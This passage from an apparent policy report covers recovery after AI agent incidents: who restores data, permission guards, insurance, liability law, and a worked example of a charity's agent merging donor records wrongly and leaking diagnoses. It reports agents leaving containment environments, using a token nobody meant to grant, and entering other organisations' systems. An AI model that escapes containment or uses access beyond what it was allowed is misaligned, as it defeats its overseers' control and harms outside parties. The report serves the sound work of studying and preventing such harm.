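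The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that the two July disclosures "do not establish an industry pattern". Later reports about DseWiki and Wikimedia added cases, but these also involved OpenAI's agents, so they are stronger evidence of a problem at OpenAI than of how common the problem is elsewhere.

There is even less evidence about recovery. The OECD's PocketOS entry records the types of harm and who suffered them, but not that Railway restored the data. The summaries in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) and *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) do not name who repaired the damage. Only two of the five rows in the table of intrusions above name anyone who did.

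These few prominent cases can't show how often public reports name the party that restored the data. Researchers could calculate this if incident databases recorded who restored the data, whose copy they used and how long it took.

### Owners, permissions, insurance and law

Naming an owner for each task before deployment takes little effort and would prevent much confusion. But this helps only if the owner has the copy, credentials and authority the task requires, and has practiced it. A supplier must also agree to its role. Naming owners does little for strangers whose systems an agent enters, since nobody knows beforehand who they will be.

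If no party both owns a correction and can carry it out, the deployer can withhold the action that would make it necessary. This is the best protection against disclosures, but it can also interrupt harmless work. In Waghmare and Sufi's recordings, their guard would have requested permission 1,904 times across 1,209 harmless runs, about 1.6 times per run. People who see too many requests may start approving them without reading them.

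Deployers could reduce those requests by letting the agent proceed when a reliable undo exists. In the same recordings, 15 of 59 additions to files met the conditions for saving a private copy first, and a simulation restored all 15 files exactly. But permissions don't work if an agent can get around them. PocketOS's agent found a token that nobody had meant to give it, and the OpenAI and Anthropic agents left environments meant to contain them.

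Cyber insurance often covers the cost of restoring data after a security breach, but a company may need additional cover for system failures or employee errors if an agent with a valid token makes a mistake. The booking company that lost $43,800 in the earlier example spent $15,000 of staff time rebuilding its records. A policy covering only that work, with a $10,000 deductible, would pay $5,000.

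Depending on the policy's wording, liability insurance can also pay parties that have no contract with the deployer, such as an organization whose systems an agent entered. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy terms for US insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. Insurers could improve recovery by requiring customers to test their backups, but insurers have little data for pricing the risk.

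The law can protect people who had no chance to negotiate. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It allows individuals to claim for destroyed or corrupted data if they don't use that data professionally. A family might have a claim if an agent deletes its photos, but a car rental firm that loses data would not.

US oil spill law offers a model for repairing systems damaged by another organization's AI agent. The company responsible for a spill must pay for the cleanup, and a public fund can pay if nobody can identify that company. Hugging Face went days without knowing whose agent had entered its systems. A similar fund for AI incidents could help a smaller victim in that position.

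The main drawback is that a company might search less carefully for incidents if it had to pay for repairs every time it found one. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing old records. The law could reduce this problem by penalizing concealment much more heavily and limiting penalties for companies that report promptly, though they would still pay the full cost of repairs.

### A worked example with a charity's donor list

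Suppose a French patients' charity uses an agent to email receipts and remove duplicate donor records. The agent runs on its vendor's servers, and the donor list is on a database platform. Some records include the donor's diagnosis.

At 10:00 the agent merges 400 pairs of records, but in 90 of those pairs the two records belong to different people. It then sends 90 receipts that reveal one donor's details to another. Staff make genuine changes to 35 of the merged records before anyone notices the error at 14:00.

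The charity's weekly export of its donor list keeps names and amounts but loses the links between donors and gifts, so the charity can't use it to restore the database. The platform keeps complete earlier versions, but only its staff can restore them, and its contract doesn't require them to. The table uses the same letters as before, without brackets because the facts are fixed.

| Task | Charity | Agent vendor | Model developer | Database platform | Email service | Donors | Gap? |
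|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | A P O | A P | – | – | – | A P | No |
| Halt | A P O | A P O | A P | – | – | – | No |
| Revoke | A P O | – | – | A P | A P | – | No |
| Keep a copy | A P O | – | – | A P | – | – | No |
| Restore | P O | – | – | A P | – | – | **Yes** |
| Compensate | A P O | – | – | – | – | – | No |
| Notify | A P O | – | – | – | – | – | No |
| Verify | A P | – | – | A P | – | A P | **Yes** |

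The restoration gap exists because EU data protection law requires the charity to be able to restore access to personal data where appropriate, but only the platform can restore these records. The charity could pay the platform to take on the task, or it could buy a backup tool that preserves the links between records. The tool would cost €40 a month, or €480 a year, and would let the charity restore the records itself, provided the agent can't reach the tool's credentials.

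The charity would name its fundraising manager to verify the repair. Checking all 400 merged pairs at one minute each would take six hours and 40 minutes. The manager would also make sure the restoration kept the 35 later changes.

Even then, nobody could recall the 90 emails. The charity would have to notify the affected donors if the disclosure put them at high risk, and it might owe them compensation. Before deploying the agent, the charity should therefore limit it to drafting receipts, not sending them. An employee can check each recipient against the original donor record and send the receipt once the two match.
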